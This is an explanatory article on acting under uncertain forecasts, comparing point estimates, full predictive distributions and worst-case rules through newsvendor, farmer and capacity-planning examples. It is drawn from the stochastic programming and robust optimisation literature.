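# Deciding with uncertain forecasts: full predictive distributions, point estimates and worst-case bounds

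## What are the three ways of acting on an uncertain forecast?

Decision-making under uncertainty is the study of how to choose when the result depends on something not yet known. For example, a shop orders stock before its customers arrive, and a grid operator decides in the afternoon which power stations to run the next day. They usually have a forecast, which may be one number (135 customers), a range (between 50 and 400), or a list of every possible outcome with its probability. Procedures built for these different kinds of forecast often recommend different actions, even when they use the same data. Operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and allocation, has worked on such procedures since the 1950s.

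*Challenges in Stochastic Programming* (Wets, 1994) describes the problem in three parts: a decision that must satisfy certain constraints, a random quantity observed only after the decision, and an evaluation of the decision given the observed value. Here x is the decision, y is the outcome, and g(x, y) is the payoff, which is the profit, or minus the cost, of choosing x when y occurs. If y were known, the planner would pick the x with the highest payoff.

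### The three rules

With y unknown, the form of the forecast determines what the planner can calculate.

- Given a point forecast ŷ, a single number such as the mean or the median: choose the x that maximises g(x, ŷ).
- Given a predictive distribution, with a probability p(y) for every possible outcome: choose the x that maximises the expected payoff, Σ p(y) · g(x, y), summed over all outcomes y.
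- Given an uncertainty set U, a range of outcomes with no probabilities attached: choose the x that maximises the smallest value of g(x, y) over all y in U.

Stochastic programming optimises the expected payoff over a distribution, and robust optimisation optimises the worst payoff over a set. Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, write all three rules in one notation, which shows that a point forecast is a predictive distribution with all its weight on one value. A planner who uses a point forecast ŷ is therefore still assigning probabilities, giving ŷ probability 1 and every other value probability 0. An uncertainty set only specifies which outcomes to consider, so a rare outcome inside it counts as much as an ordinary one.

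Maximising an average payoff makes sense for someone who will face the same choice many times and does not mind bad outcomes along the way. Otherwise it can look reckless. Shapiro (2009), in the lectures *Stochastic Programming*, gives the example of an investor who maximises expected wealth and therefore puts all the money into the asset with the highest expected return. The usual fix is to keep maximising an average but change the payoff. Shapiro sets a target for wealth and uses a payoff that penalises each unit of shortfall more than it rewards a unit of surplus, so that the spread of outcomes affects the choice.

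### A stocking problem

The standard small example is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Here each unit costs 2, sells for 10 and is worthless if unsold. Demand will be 50, 100, 200 or 400 units, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The median demand is 100, and the mean is 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 + 0.1 × 400 = 135. Ordering x units when demand is d earns a profit of 10 · min(x, d) − 2x.

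| Order | Reason for choosing it | Profit at demand 50 (the lowest profit) | Profit at demand 100 | Profit at demand 200 | Profit at demand 400 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | best guaranteed profit | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | median as point forecast | 300 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 650 |
| 135 | mean as point forecast | 230 | 730 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 685 |
| 200 | best expected profit | 100 | 600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 750 |
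| 400 | meets all demand | −300 | 200 | 1,200 | 3,200 | 550 |

A planner who treats 135 as certain orders 135, because each unit up to that number appears to earn 8 and each unit beyond it appears to lose 2. The order would be the same if units cost 9 instead of 2, because once demand is treated as certain, any positive margin justifies stocking exactly that much. Actual demand always differs from this order by at least 35 units.

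Ordering 200 earns 65 more on average than ordering the mean, and 350 more than the safe order of 50. Expected profit changes linearly between the four possible demands, so no order in between does better. The best order is the quantile of demand given by (price − cost) / price, here 0.8, a standard result that *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information* (2020) restates. However, the planner who orders 200 makes only 100 on three days in ten.

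How far the rules diverge depends on the numbers in the problem. Fearnhead's *Evaluating Solutions for Making Decisions Under Uncertainty* gives an example with two newspapers and three equally likely kinds of day, on which customers want 120, 80 or 40 copies of the first paper and 105, 70 or 35 of the second. Ordering the mean demand for each, 80 and 70 copies, earns £241 a day on average. The best plan over the whole distribution orders 80 and 105 copies and earns £248. The first paper costs half its selling price, so an unsold copy loses as much money as a missed sale, and the best order is still the mean. The second sells for three and a half times its cost, so extra copies are worth the risk. The gain is about 3%, compared with more than 9% in the table above.

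### Worst case of what?

A planner who measures the worst case by profit orders 50. For an order of x, the lowest possible profit is 8x up to 50 and 500 − 2x above that, so it rises until the order reaches 50 and then falls. The worst-case order always equals the lowest demand in the uncertainty set, so raising the highest possible demand from 400 to 4,000 would not change it.

The planner can instead minimize costs. In Shapiro's version of the newsvendor problem, the seller has to serve every customer and buys any missing units afterwards at a higher price. If that price is 10 and leftovers cost nothing to store, an order of x units costs 2x + 10 · max(d − x, 0) when demand is d. For any order up to 400, the cost is highest when demand is 400, where it equals 4,000 − 8x, so minimizing the worst-case cost means ordering 400. The worst-case order has moved from the bottom of the range to the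 top, although the unit cost, the figure of 10 and the four demands are unchanged.

The expected-value order is 200 in both versions. For every order and every demand d, the profit in the first version equals 10d minus the cost in the second. The average of 10d is 1,350 whatever the planner orders, so the order with the highest expected profit also has the lowest expected cost. In a worst-case calculation the term 10d does not cancel, because the worst demand is 50 for profit and 400 for cost. A planner told to "plan for the worst" therefore also needs to know whether to guard against unsold stock, which means ordering 50, or against shortage, which means ordering 400.

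A firm can also minimise its largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best decision in hindsight. According to *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012), Perakis and Roels proposed this in 2008 as a less conservative aim than maximising the worst profit. In the stocking problem, each missing unit loses 8 of profit and each leftover unit wastes 2. The largest regret from ordering x units is smallest where 8 × (400 − x) equals 2 × (x − 50), which gives an order of 330.

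Sometimes both ends of the range are equally bad. Delage and Iancu (2015), in *Robust Multistage Decision Making*, consider a retailer who pays 0.5 per unit ordered, 1 per unit left over and 1 per unit short, with demand anywhere between 0 and 2. Ordering 1 limits the total cost to 1.5, which the retailer pays when demand is either 0 or 2. If the modeller instead takes the worst case of the leftover cost and the shortage cost separately, the model in effect adds the leftover cost at a demand of 0 to the shortage cost at a demand of 2, although the two cannot occur together. It then gives an optimal order of zero, for which the true worst-case cost is 2. Delage and Iancu warn that careless formulations of this kind can mislead practitioners into thinking that robust plans are necessarily overcautious.

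### Recourse, scenarios and out-of-sample tests

The table assumes that the planner orders once and accepts the result, but many real problems allow a later correction. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, describes these problems in three steps: the planner makes a decision today, a random event happens overnight, and tomorrow the planner acts to correct its effects. Operations researchers call the corrective action recourse and the whole problem a two-stage problem. The planner minimises c(x) + E[Q(x, y)], where c(x) is the cost of the decision made now and Q(x, y) is the cost of the best correction available once y is known. Buying missing units at 10 is an example of recourse.

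Late corrections tend to be expensive because people make them in a hurry (Swamy and Shmoys 2006), so the planner chooses between paying less to commit before the outcome is known and paying more to commit afterwards. Censor and Zenios (1997) discuss an example from air traffic control in *Parallel Optimization*. Bad weather may cut the capacity of a destination airport. Before they know whether it will, controllers can hold a flight on the ground, which is safe and fairly cheap, or let it leave and perhaps have it wait in the air.

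A scenario is one possible outcome or course of events, with a probability. The four demand levels in the stocking problem are scenarios. Shapiro shows how to turn a two-stage problem with a finite list of scenarios and linear costs and constraints into one large linear program, which standard software can solve. The program contains a single copy of today's decision, which must be the same in every scenario because nobody yet knows which one will occur, and a separate copy of the recourse decision for each scenario. The number of scenarios grows quickly. Ten independent quantities with four possible values each make 4¹⁰ scenarios, a little over a million, so planners usually work with a sample.

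Machine learning has added a new source of samples. Hong, Huang and Li (2026), in *Contextual Decision Making*, study planners who train a generative model on past data, use it to produce scenarios that fit the day's circumstances, and minimise the average cost over those scenarios. Their bound on the resulting loss has two terms. The first is proportional to the error in the learned distribution and stays the same however many scenarios the planner draws. The second shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios, so quadrupling the number halves it. They compare this method with learning the expected cost of each decision directly and find that neither is always better. Learning the cost directly is a narrower task, which helps when data are scarce, while a model of the whole distribution can serve several departments whose decisions depend on the same uncertain quantity.

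Comparing these methods requires a fair way to score them. The expected profits in the table are correct only if the probabilities are. Suppose the seller took the probabilities from ten recorded days, with demand of 50 on three days, 100 on four, 200 on two and 400 on one. On those days an order of 200 would have averaged 750. Now suppose the next ten days are identical except that demand is 100 instead of 400 on the last one. Orders of 100, 135 and 200 then all average 650, so 200 no longer has an advantage. An out-of-sample test scores a decision on data that wasn't used to choose it, like the second ten days. Sadana and colleagues note that scores on the original data are known to be too optimistic. The planner chose the decision that did best on that data, and some of its success was luck. But holding data back leaves less for finding a good decision, so researchers have looked for ways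 to estimate the bias and subtract it instead.

### Origins

Worst-case planning was the first of the three to become a formal rule. Abraham Wald defined minimax decision rules, which minimise the largest expected loss, in a 1939 paper that MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald* describes as probably his most important. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) used the theory of two-person zero-sum games to show that such rules exist under weak conditions. For payoffs, the rule becomes maximin, which selects the option with the highest minimum payoff. Sniedovich's tutorial *Wald's Mighty Maximin* gives an example with three options and five scenarios. The first option pays 5, 4, 4, 6 or 9, the second 8, 9, 7, 1 or 2, and the third 8, 8, 3, 7 or 5. Their lowest payoffs are 4, 1 and 3, so maximin selects the first option. If the scenarios were equally likely, the third option would have the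 highest average payoff, 6.2 against 5.6 for the first, but maximin makes no assumption about which scenarios are more likely.

Stochastic programming dates from 1955. Dantzig (1955), in *Linear Programming Under Uncertainty*, divided a plan into stages and fixed only the first stage's quantities, letting the rest depend on demands that arrive later. Dantzig assumed that a feasible correction remains after any early choice. E. M. L. Beale also published work on this kind of problem in 1955. *Management Science* reprinted Dantzig's paper in 2004 as one of the ten most influential of its first fifty years.

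Madansky (1960), in *Use of the "expected value solution" in linear programming under uncertainty*, compared two ways of handling uncertain numbers, replacing them with their means and replacing them with pessimistic estimates. He called the second the "fat" technique. Madansky (1961), in *Methods of solution of linear programs under uncertainty*, added a third, the two-stage program.

Robust optimisation in its present sense goes back to Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, who required a plan to satisfy its constraints for every value in a set of data. In practice this meant assuming the worst value of every uncertain number at once, and Delage and Iancu blame the resulting caution for the method's slow uptake. Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, says the idea was ignored for over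 two decades until it was revived around 1997. He also shows that ignoring even tiny uncertainty can be dangerous. In 13 of 90 problems from a standard test library, random changes of 0.01% in the uncertain data made the supposedly optimal plan violate some constraints by more than half.

Nemirovski also favors working with sets because in many cases there is no natural way to assign probabilities. Wets had acknowledged in 1994 that planners seldom know the true distribution in practice, but he still defended stochastic programming. He argued that a model that allows a sales forecast to take even two values must lead to a better decision than a model that fixes it at one. That argument is persuasive as long as the weights on the two values are roughly right. Robust methods had been criticized as too cautious, and those developed in the late 1990s addressed this by letting the planner adjust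 the size of the uncertainty set.

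## When is a single number enough?

A planner can often replace a whole distribution with one number without making a worse decision, but the right number depends on the losses from different errors. In the stocking problem, a seller who treated demand as certain to be 200 would place the best order, while using the mean or the median would lead to a worse one.

### Mean, median and quantile

Suppose a forecaster must report one number x for an uncertain quantity Y and then pays a penalty that depends on the error. If the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty is

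E[(x − Y)²] = (x − μ)² + Var(Y),

where μ is the mean of Y and Var(Y) is its variance. The forecaster has no control over the variance, so the best report is μ.

If the penalty is the absolute error, raising the report x by one unit reduces the penalty by 1 when Y lies above x and increases it by 1 when it doesn't. Raising x therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as Y is more likely than not to lie above x, so the best report is the median.

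Now let each unit of shortage cost u and each unit of excess cost o. Adding one unit to x saves u with probability P(Y > x) and costs o with probability P(Y ≤ x). The extra unit is worth adding as long as

u · P(Y > x) > o · P(Y ≤ x), which is the same as P(Y ≤ x) < u / (u + o).

The best x is the quantile of Y at level u / (u + o), which is the smallest value y for which the probability that Y ≤ y is at least u / (u + o). When the two costs are equal, the level is 0.5 and the best x is the median.

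In the stocking problem, each unit short loses the margin of 8 and each unit left over wastes its cost of 2, so the level is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. Demand is at most 100 with probability 0.7 and at most 200 with probability 0.9, so the best order is 200. Each unit between 100 and 200 adds 8 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = 1 to expected profit, and each unit beyond 200 subtracts 1. If the unit cost rose from 2 to 5, the level would fall to 0.5 and the best order to 100. At a unit cost of 8, the best order would be 50. The mean is not the single best order at any unit cost, though at a cost of exactly 3 it ties with every other order from 100 to 200.

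This quantile also doesn't depend on how large the highest demand is. If it were 4,000 instead of 400, the mean would rise from 135 to 495, but the best order would still be 200, because the chance of selling the 201st unit would still be one in ten.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) works out the best number to report under several other penalties, including the absolute percentage error, which divides the error by the actual outcome. Three surveys it cites, from 1995 to 2007, found that between 44% and 52% of business respondents used this measure. The table applies the paper's results to the demand distribution of the stocking problem.

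| Penalty | Best report | Stocking problem |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean | 135 |
| Absolute error | median | 100 |
| 8 per unit short, 2 per unit over | 0.8 quantile | 200 |
| Absolute error divided by the outcome | median after weighting each outcome y by 1/y | 50 |
| Absolute error divided by the forecast | median after weighting each outcome y by y | 200 |

Percentage error heavily penalizes overestimates on slow days. A forecaster judged by it does best to report 50, the lowest possible demand, but a shop that stocked that amount would run out on seven days in ten.

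### Certainty equivalence

In some problems, the best action under uncertainty is the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. Economists call this certainty equivalence. Simon (1956), in *Dynamic Programming Under Uncertainty with a Quadratic Criterion Function*, and Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, proved it for plans that run over many periods. The conditions are strict: the payoff must be quadratic, each period's state must be a linear function of the previous state and action plus a random shock, and the planner's actions must not affect the distribution of the shocks. Under these conditions, the planner can work out today's action from the mean forecasts alone, then do the same next period with new forecasts. Hard limits on the actions can break the result.

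The case of a single period shows why. A government wants national output y to reach a target y*. Each unit of its policy x raises output by b, and a random shock e comes on top, so y = bx + e. If ē is the mean shock, the expected squared miss is

E[(y − y*)²] = (bx + ē − y*)² + Var(e).

The policy affects only the first term, which is zero when x = (y* − ē) / b. A larger variance increases the expected miss but does not change the best policy.

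Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy*, considered a government that is also unsure of b, the effect of its own policy. The error in b is multiplied by x, so a bigger intervention makes the result more uncertain. Write g for the gap y* − ē, and let b have mean b̄ and variance σ² and be independent of the shock. The expected squared miss becomes

(b̄x − g)² + σ²x² + Var(e),

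and the best policy is x = b̄g / (b̄² + σ²), which is smaller than the g / b̄ that a government would choose if it took b̄ as certain.

For example, suppose the gap is 10 and, ignoring the shock, each unit of stimulus raises output by either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. A government that plans on the mean effect of 1 spends 10 units. Output then rises by 5 or 15, so the squared miss is 25 either way. A more cautious government that spends 8 units expects to fall short by 2, but it does better on average. Output rises by 4 or 12, and the squared misses of 36 and 4 average 20.

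This caution depends on b and the shock being independent. If stimulus tends to work best when the shock is worst, the best policy can be larger than 10 units. A single number can still give the right answer in the example, because a government that assumed each unit adds exactly 1.25 would spend 8. But 1.25 is not the mean effect, and calculating it requires knowing the variance.

### Uncertain costs with known constraints

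The mean is also enough when the uncertain numbers are costs that multiply the planner's chosen quantities and the constraints are certain. If a plan uses quantities w₁, w₂ and so on at uncertain unit costs c₁, c₂ and so on, then

E[c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …] = E[c₁]w₁ + E[c₂]w₂ + …

The spread of the costs and the correlations between them do not affect which option has the lowest average total cost. For example, a driver who wants the shortest average journey needs only the mean travel time on each road.

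The forecast of the mean does not have to be accurate everywhere. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, Liu (2026) gives an example of a driver choosing between two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather. The driver should switch routes where the expected cost of the second crosses 1. A line that fits the cost data well overall puts the switch near 4 on the scale of conditions, but it should be near 1. A line with a much poorer fit puts the switch in about the right place and gives nearly optimal choices. Errors far from the switching point don't matter because the driver picks the same route anyway.

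The rule fails if the planner can wait to see some of the outcomes before choosing. Suppose a commuter can take a 50-minute train or drive to a junction where two roads lead into town. Each road makes the whole trip last 30 or 90 minutes with equal probability, independently of the other. Both roads average 60 minutes, so the train is better if the commuter compares only the means. But if a sign at the junction shows which roads are clear, the trip takes 90 minutes only when both are blocked, which happens a quarter of the time. The drive then averages 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 90 = 45 minutes, so the commuter should drive.

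A single number is also not enough when the constraints are uncertain. In the stocking problem, the seller cannot sell more than the demand, which is unknown. Investors who dislike variance also need more than a single number, because a portfolio's variance depends on the spread of returns and how they move together.

### Forecasts with many users

A forecaster who publishes one number for the general public has no single payoff to optimize. Gneiting shows why this matters with a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, in which the ranking of three forecasters depended on the error measure. One forecaster knew how the values arose and always reported the true mean for the day. An "optimist" reported 5 every day, and a "pessimist" reported 0.05. The informed forecaster had by far the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against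 the informed forecaster's 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast. An informed forecaster who knew that the penalty was absolute error would have reported the median, which here was a little under half the mean, and averaged 0.86.

A forecast of the 2022 monkeypox outbreak shows how far apart the mean and the median can be. Metaculus, a website that collects users' forecasts, asked how many people would be infected that year. It combined the distributions from 203 users and displayed the median, about 248,000. The blog post *Metaculus and medians* calculates a mean of about 1.7 million from the same distribution, seven times as many. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of almost 5 million infections or more, which greatly raises the mean but has little effect on the median. A health agency whose costs rise in proportion to infections should plan on the mean.

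However, the mean depends on the upper tail, which is the least trustworthy part of the forecast. The figure of 1.7 million excludes everything beyond the 95th percentile, and including outcomes up to the 99th raises it to about 4.7 million. The blogger suspects that most users paid little attention to outcomes that extreme. Another advantage of the median is that a few absurd answers can't move it far.

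A forecaster who publishes the whole distribution doesn't have to choose a single number. If the probabilities are correct, each user can combine them with their own payoffs to find their best decision. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) showed that only the true distribution is best for all users at once. Clements (2005), in *Decision-based Evaluation*, gives this result as a reason to check forecast distributions against outcomes.

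The stocking problem shows why a wrong distribution always leads someone to a wrong decision. Suppose a forecast assigns 0.1 too much probability to a demand of 100 and 0.1 too little to a demand of 200. A seller with a unit cost of 5 orders 100, which is still right. A seller with a unit cost of 2.5 should stock a unit only if the chance of selling it is above 25%. Under the forecast, that chance is 20% for units beyond the first 100, so this seller also orders 100. The true chance is 30%, so the seller should have ordered 200.

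Many companies still need a single number, such as a delivery date. Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting*, used more than 5 million online orders to predict how many days early or late a parcel would arrive. One of their methods produces a full distribution by taking an ordinary prediction and adding each error the model made on a separate set of past orders. They then report the quantile level that gave the lowest total penalty on validation data. The penalty is the root mean squared error over all orders plus half the root mean squared error over late orders.

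With this method, the median gave exactly the right day for 60.2% of orders in the test data and identified 73.4% of late deliveries. The tuned quantile was right for 54.3% and identified 79.4%. The retailer's existing system, based on fixed transit times, was right for 49.5% and identified 3.8%. Most of the improvement in identifying late deliveries therefore came from the better model. Tuning the quantile added a smaller gain but made more dates wrong. An ordinary regression without a distribution identified 75.2% of late deliveries, but the distribution lets the retailer change the weight on late orders without training a new model. Ye and colleagues measured forecast errors and did not test whether the new dates led to cheaper shipping decisions.

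### Choosing the scenario to fit the decision

The stocking problem has one uncertain quantity, but a large plan may have hundreds. *Forecasting Outside the Box* (Homem-de-Mello, Valencia and colleagues, 2024) proves that many two-stage problems can still be solved with a single scenario. The result applies when the uncertainty concerns quantities such as demand, recourse costs are certain, and some correction is always available. In such problems, the first-stage decision that is best under the full distribution is also optimal for some single scenario. If that scenario has only one optimal solution, the planner can find the decision by solving for that scenario alone. The result does not cover problems with uncertain recourse prices or returns, such as many investment models.

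The scenario is constructed from the best decision, so in the stocking problem it is a demand of 200, the same as the best order. One more unit of stock either raises profit by 8 or lowers it by 2, depending on demand, so its average effect lies between those two values. When demand is fixed at 200, profit rises by 8 per unit up to an order of 200 and falls by 2 per unit after that, so it peaks at 200. The general proof constructs the same kind of peak around a plan with many quantities.

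The planner therefore has to know the best decision before constructing the scenario. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (2025) proves a similar result for another class of problems, and its proof also sets the forecast equal to the best decision. Homem-de-Mello and colleagues acknowledge that finding the scenario is as hard as solving the original problem. They also warn that the scenario may be impossible or may ignore how the uncertain quantities depend on each other.

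The theorem is more useful for repeated decisions, because the planner can learn the right number from experience. The planner starts with a forecasting formula that has adjustable parameters. For each past day, the planner makes a forecast, finds the best plan as if the forecast were certain, and calculates what that plan would have cost given what happened. A search procedure then adjusts the parameters to reduce the total cost. Planners can use simulation to tune other parts of a deterministic plan in a similar way. *Application-Driven Learning* (2021) applies the idea to electricity demand and reserves. Power system operators already add a rule-of-thumb margin to their demand forecasts, and Homem-de-Mello and colleagues point out that this practice is correct as long as the margin is the right size.

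They tested tuned forecasts on two simulated problems, one with 20 resources and 30 clients and the other with 5 warehouses and 12 delivery locations, and scored each plan on 1,000 new draws of demand. In most cases the tuned forecasts did about as well as methods that used many scenarios, or better, while forecasts fitted to minimise squared error usually did much worse. In the resource problem, a tuned straight-line formula lost its advantage when demand depended on the predictors in a strongly nonlinear way, and a version that first divided the data into groups did better.

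One number can also be easier to learn than a distribution. In *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation*, Er and Liu (2025) looked for demand figures that would lead planners to the right staffing levels, and tested their method on patient arrivals at a hospital. The resulting staffing plans cost less than plans based on mean arrivals and less than plans from two methods that used samples of past demand. One of the sampling methods needed about 20 times as much training data to reach the same cost.

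But Er and Liu also found a small problem in which no single demand forecast leads to the best plan. A firm serves two types of customer. It can buy specialised capacity for each type, or flexible capacity that serves both at 6 per unit. Each specialised kind costs less than 6 per unit, and one unit of each costs 9 in total. Three customers will arrive, all of the first type or all of the second, with equal probability. The best plan is to buy three flexible units for 18, since covering both cases with specialised capacity would cost 27. But a single forecast specifies how many customers of each type will come, and specialised capacity is always cheaper for known numbers, so a planner who works from one forecast never buys flexible capacity. Planning on the mean of 1.5 customers of each type leads the firm to buy 1.5 units of each specialised kind. With penalties of 30 and 32 for each customer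 of the first and second type it turns away, its expected cost is 60 instead of 18. The theorem doesn't apply here because the problem fails its conditions. The theorem also allows the scenario to change figures that are certain in reality, while Er and Liu allow changes only to demand.

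## How much is lost by planning on the mean or the median?

In the stocking problem, ordering the mean demand of 135 earns 685 a day on average, and the best order, 200, earns 750. The difference of 65 is the value of the stochastic solution, which is the expected gain from optimising over the whole distribution instead of planning for its mean. Ordering the median of 100 earns 650, which is 100 less than the best order earns.

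If the seller knew each day's demand before ordering, the order would always match demand and every unit would earn 8, for an average of 8 × 135 = 1,080 a day. Always ordering 200 earns an average of 750, so knowing demand in advance would add 1,080 − 750 = 330 a day. This gain is the expected value of perfect information. No forecast is worth more than this to the seller, because none can be better than knowing demand exactly.

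### Putting the values in order

Let μ be the mean of the uncertain outcome Y. Let x* be the decision with the best expected payoff, and x̄ the decision that would be best if Y were sure to equal μ. Then

value of the stochastic solution = E[g(x*, Y)] − E[g(x̄, Y)],

expected value of perfect information = E[max g(x, Y)] − E[g(x*, Y)],

where max g(x, Y) is the highest payoff available to someone who knows Y. Madansky (1960), in *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems*, studied how such quantities bound each other. For payoffs, the order is

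E[g(x̄, Y)] ≤ E[g(x*, Y)] ≤ E[max g(x, Y)] ≤ max g(x, μ).

In the stocking problem the four values are 685, 750, 1,080 and 1,080. No decision has a higher expected payoff than x*, and that includes the mean plan x̄. A planner who knows Y in advance can still choose x*, so advance knowledge cannot lower the average payoff. Therefore, neither measure can be negative.

The remaining inequality is that the average payoff with advance knowledge is no higher than the payoff a planner expects after replacing Y with its mean. It follows from Jensen's inequality and holds for linear programs in which the uncertain numbers are amounts such as demands or capacities. If one plan is best for a demand of 100 and another for a demand of 200, combining half of each gives a plan that is feasible at a demand of 150 and earns at least the average of their profits. The best profit at 150 is therefore at least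 the average of the best profits at 100 and 200.

In the stocking problem, the profit a planner expects when assuming mean demand equals the average profit with advance knowledge of demand, because the best profit is always 8 per unit of demand. If the shop had shelf space for only 200 units, a planner who assumed the mean demand of 135 would still expect a profit of 1,080. But even with advance knowledge, the shop would average only 920, because it could not serve every customer on the busiest days.

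These inequalities give a quick check on whether uncertainty matters. The two measures add up to no more than the gap between the profit the mean plan appears to earn and the profit it earns on average. In the stocking problem the gap is 1,080 − 685 = 395, which equals the sum of the two measures, 330 + 65. A planner can calculate the gap without finding x*, and if it is small, there is little to gain from a better model or a better forecast.

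The check can fail when prices are uncertain. Suppose a buyer needs one unit and can pay 2 now or wait for a price that will be 1 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4. The mean later price is 1.5, so the buyer waits and pays 1.5 on average, as planned. The gap is zero, but a buyer who knew the later price would pay only 1.25 on average.

### The farmer's problem

In *Introduction to Stochastic Programming*, Birge and Louveaux use an example with recourse, in which a farmer has 500 acres for wheat, corn and sugar beets. The cattle need 200 tons of wheat and 240 tons of corn, and after the harvest the farmer can sell any surplus grain or buy any shortfall at 40% above the selling price. Beets sell for $36 a ton up to a quota of 6,000 tons and for $10 a ton beyond it. Depending on the weather, all yields are average, 20% above average or 20% below, with equal probability, and the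 farmer has to plant before knowing which. The table lists the planting plans alongside the yearly profits that Vatn (2024) calculated in *The Farmers Problem*.

| Plan | Acres of wheat, corn, beets | Profit in a good year | Profit in an average year | Profit in a bad year | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the mean yields | 120, 80, 300 | $148,000 | $118,600 | $55,120 | $107,240 |
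| Best expected profit | 170, 80, 250 | $167,000 | $109,350 | $48,820 | $108,390 |
| Weather known before planting | different each year | $167,667 | $118,600 | $59,950 | $115,406 |

The value of the stochastic solution, which is the expected profit lost by planning on the mean, is $1,150, or about 1% of profit. Perfect information is worth about $7,016. The mean plan grows just enough beets to fill the quota in an average year. Compared with an acre of wheat, each of its last 50 acres of beets earns $185 more in an average year and $126 more in a bad one, but $380 less in a good year, because the extra beets sell at the low price. The average loss is $23 an acre, which over 50 acres gives the full $1,150.

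The plan with the higher expected profit earns less than the mean plan in two years out of three, and its profits vary more. A farmer who could not afford a bad year might reasonably prefer the mean plan. The value of the stochastic solution measures only the gain in average profit.

### What makes the loss large or small

The loss from planning on the mean or the median depends largely on how the cost of ordering too much compares with the cost of ordering too little. The next table changes only the unit cost in the stocking problem and keeps the selling price at 10.

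| Unit cost | Best order | Best expected profit | Loss from ordering the mean | Loss from ordering the median | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 to 400 | 950 | 130 | 200 | 265 |
| 2 | 200 | 750 | 65 | 100 | 330 |
| 3 | 100 to 200 | 550 | 0 | 0 | 395 |
| 5 | 100 | 350 | 70 | 0 | 325 |
| 8 | 50 | 100 | 225 | 50 | 170 |

At a unit cost of 3, ordering the mean earns as much on average as the best order, although demand is as uncertain as before and perfect information is worth more than in any other row. At a unit cost of 8, a seller who orders the mean loses an average of 125 a day, while ordering 50 would earn 100.

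In the bottom row, using the distribution is worth more than perfect information would add afterwards. The same is true in some larger problems. *Securing the Flow* (2026) plans shipping routes and energy storage for times when a strait or canal may close. The value of the stochastic solution there is 1.35% of total cost, and the value of perfect information is 0.03%, so a planner would gain far more from using the full distribution of the existing forecast than from buying a better forecast.

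The loss is zero by theorem in some problems, such as those with quadratic payoffs described earlier. It can also be zero because the same decision is best for almost every outcome. *Stochastic Distribution Network Reconfiguration under Load Uncertainty* (2026) looks at which lines to connect in 12 electricity networks when loads are uncertain. In seven networks, planning on the mean loads produced the same layout as planning on all the scenarios. The layouts differed in the other five, but among the ten cases the software solved to proven optimality, the difference in losses was at most 0.0017%.

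The mean tends to be a poor guide when outcomes are skewed. If the highest demand in the stocking problem were 4,000 instead of 400, ordering the mean would cost 295 a day instead of 65, while ordering the median would still cost 100. Averaging can also hide a rare disaster. A clinic that stays dry nine years in ten and floods to two metres in the tenth has an average flood depth of 20 centimetres, which may not seem to justify much protection. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) finds that planning on average depths leads planners to substantially underinvest in protecting medical buildings.

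Mistakes cost more when the planner cannot correct them. Suppose the seller in the stocking problem could buy missing units at 3 each after seeing demand. A shortage would then cost only 1 per unit, the best order would be 100, and ordering the mean would lose 38.5 a day instead of 65. But being able to correct a decision does not always help a planner who uses the mean. If the seller could instead return unsold units for a full refund, leftovers would cost nothing and the best order would be 400. Ordering the mean of 135 would then lose 316 a day, because the seller would never order enough to need the refund.

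The loss has no upper limit if the mean plan breaks a constraint that the planner must satisfy. In another of Birge and Louveaux's examples, a firm buys two resources before it knows demand and must then meet at least 80% of the demand for each of two products. Planning on mean demand leads it to buy 24.6 units of one resource and 34 of the other, but when demand is highest it needs at least 27.2 and 41.6, so Birge and Louveaux treat the cost of the mean plan as infinite. In practice, the planner would have to decide how bad it is to miss the 80% requirement before calculating the loss.

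The simple check described above is useless in this case because it only shows that the loss is between zero and infinity. *The value of the stochastic solution* (Birge, 1982) derives tighter bounds from smaller problems, each containing a reference scenario, such as the highest demand, and one other scenario. For the firm with two resources, the lower and upper bounds on the best expected cost are both 30.94, so that is the exact cost.

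### Why solving each scenario separately can miss the best plan

Planners who distrust a single forecast often run a sensitivity analysis, solving the problem again with different numbers to see whether the plan changes. In *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming*, Higle and Wallace (2003) argue that planners can be wrong to trust a plan because it stays the same. Each calculation treats one set of numbers as certain, so it gives the planner no reason to pay for flexibility.

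Their example is a company that makes desks, tables and chairs, which sell for $60, $40 and $10. A chair costs $10.60 in materials and labour, so it loses 60 cents. Demand for desks, tables and chairs has three scenarios: 50, 20 and 200 (probability 0.3); 150, 110 and 225 (probability 0.4); and 250, 250 and 500 (probability 0.3). In every scenario, the best plan is to make exactly as many desks and tables as customers want and no chairs. Sensitivity analysis confirms that this holds for any demand.

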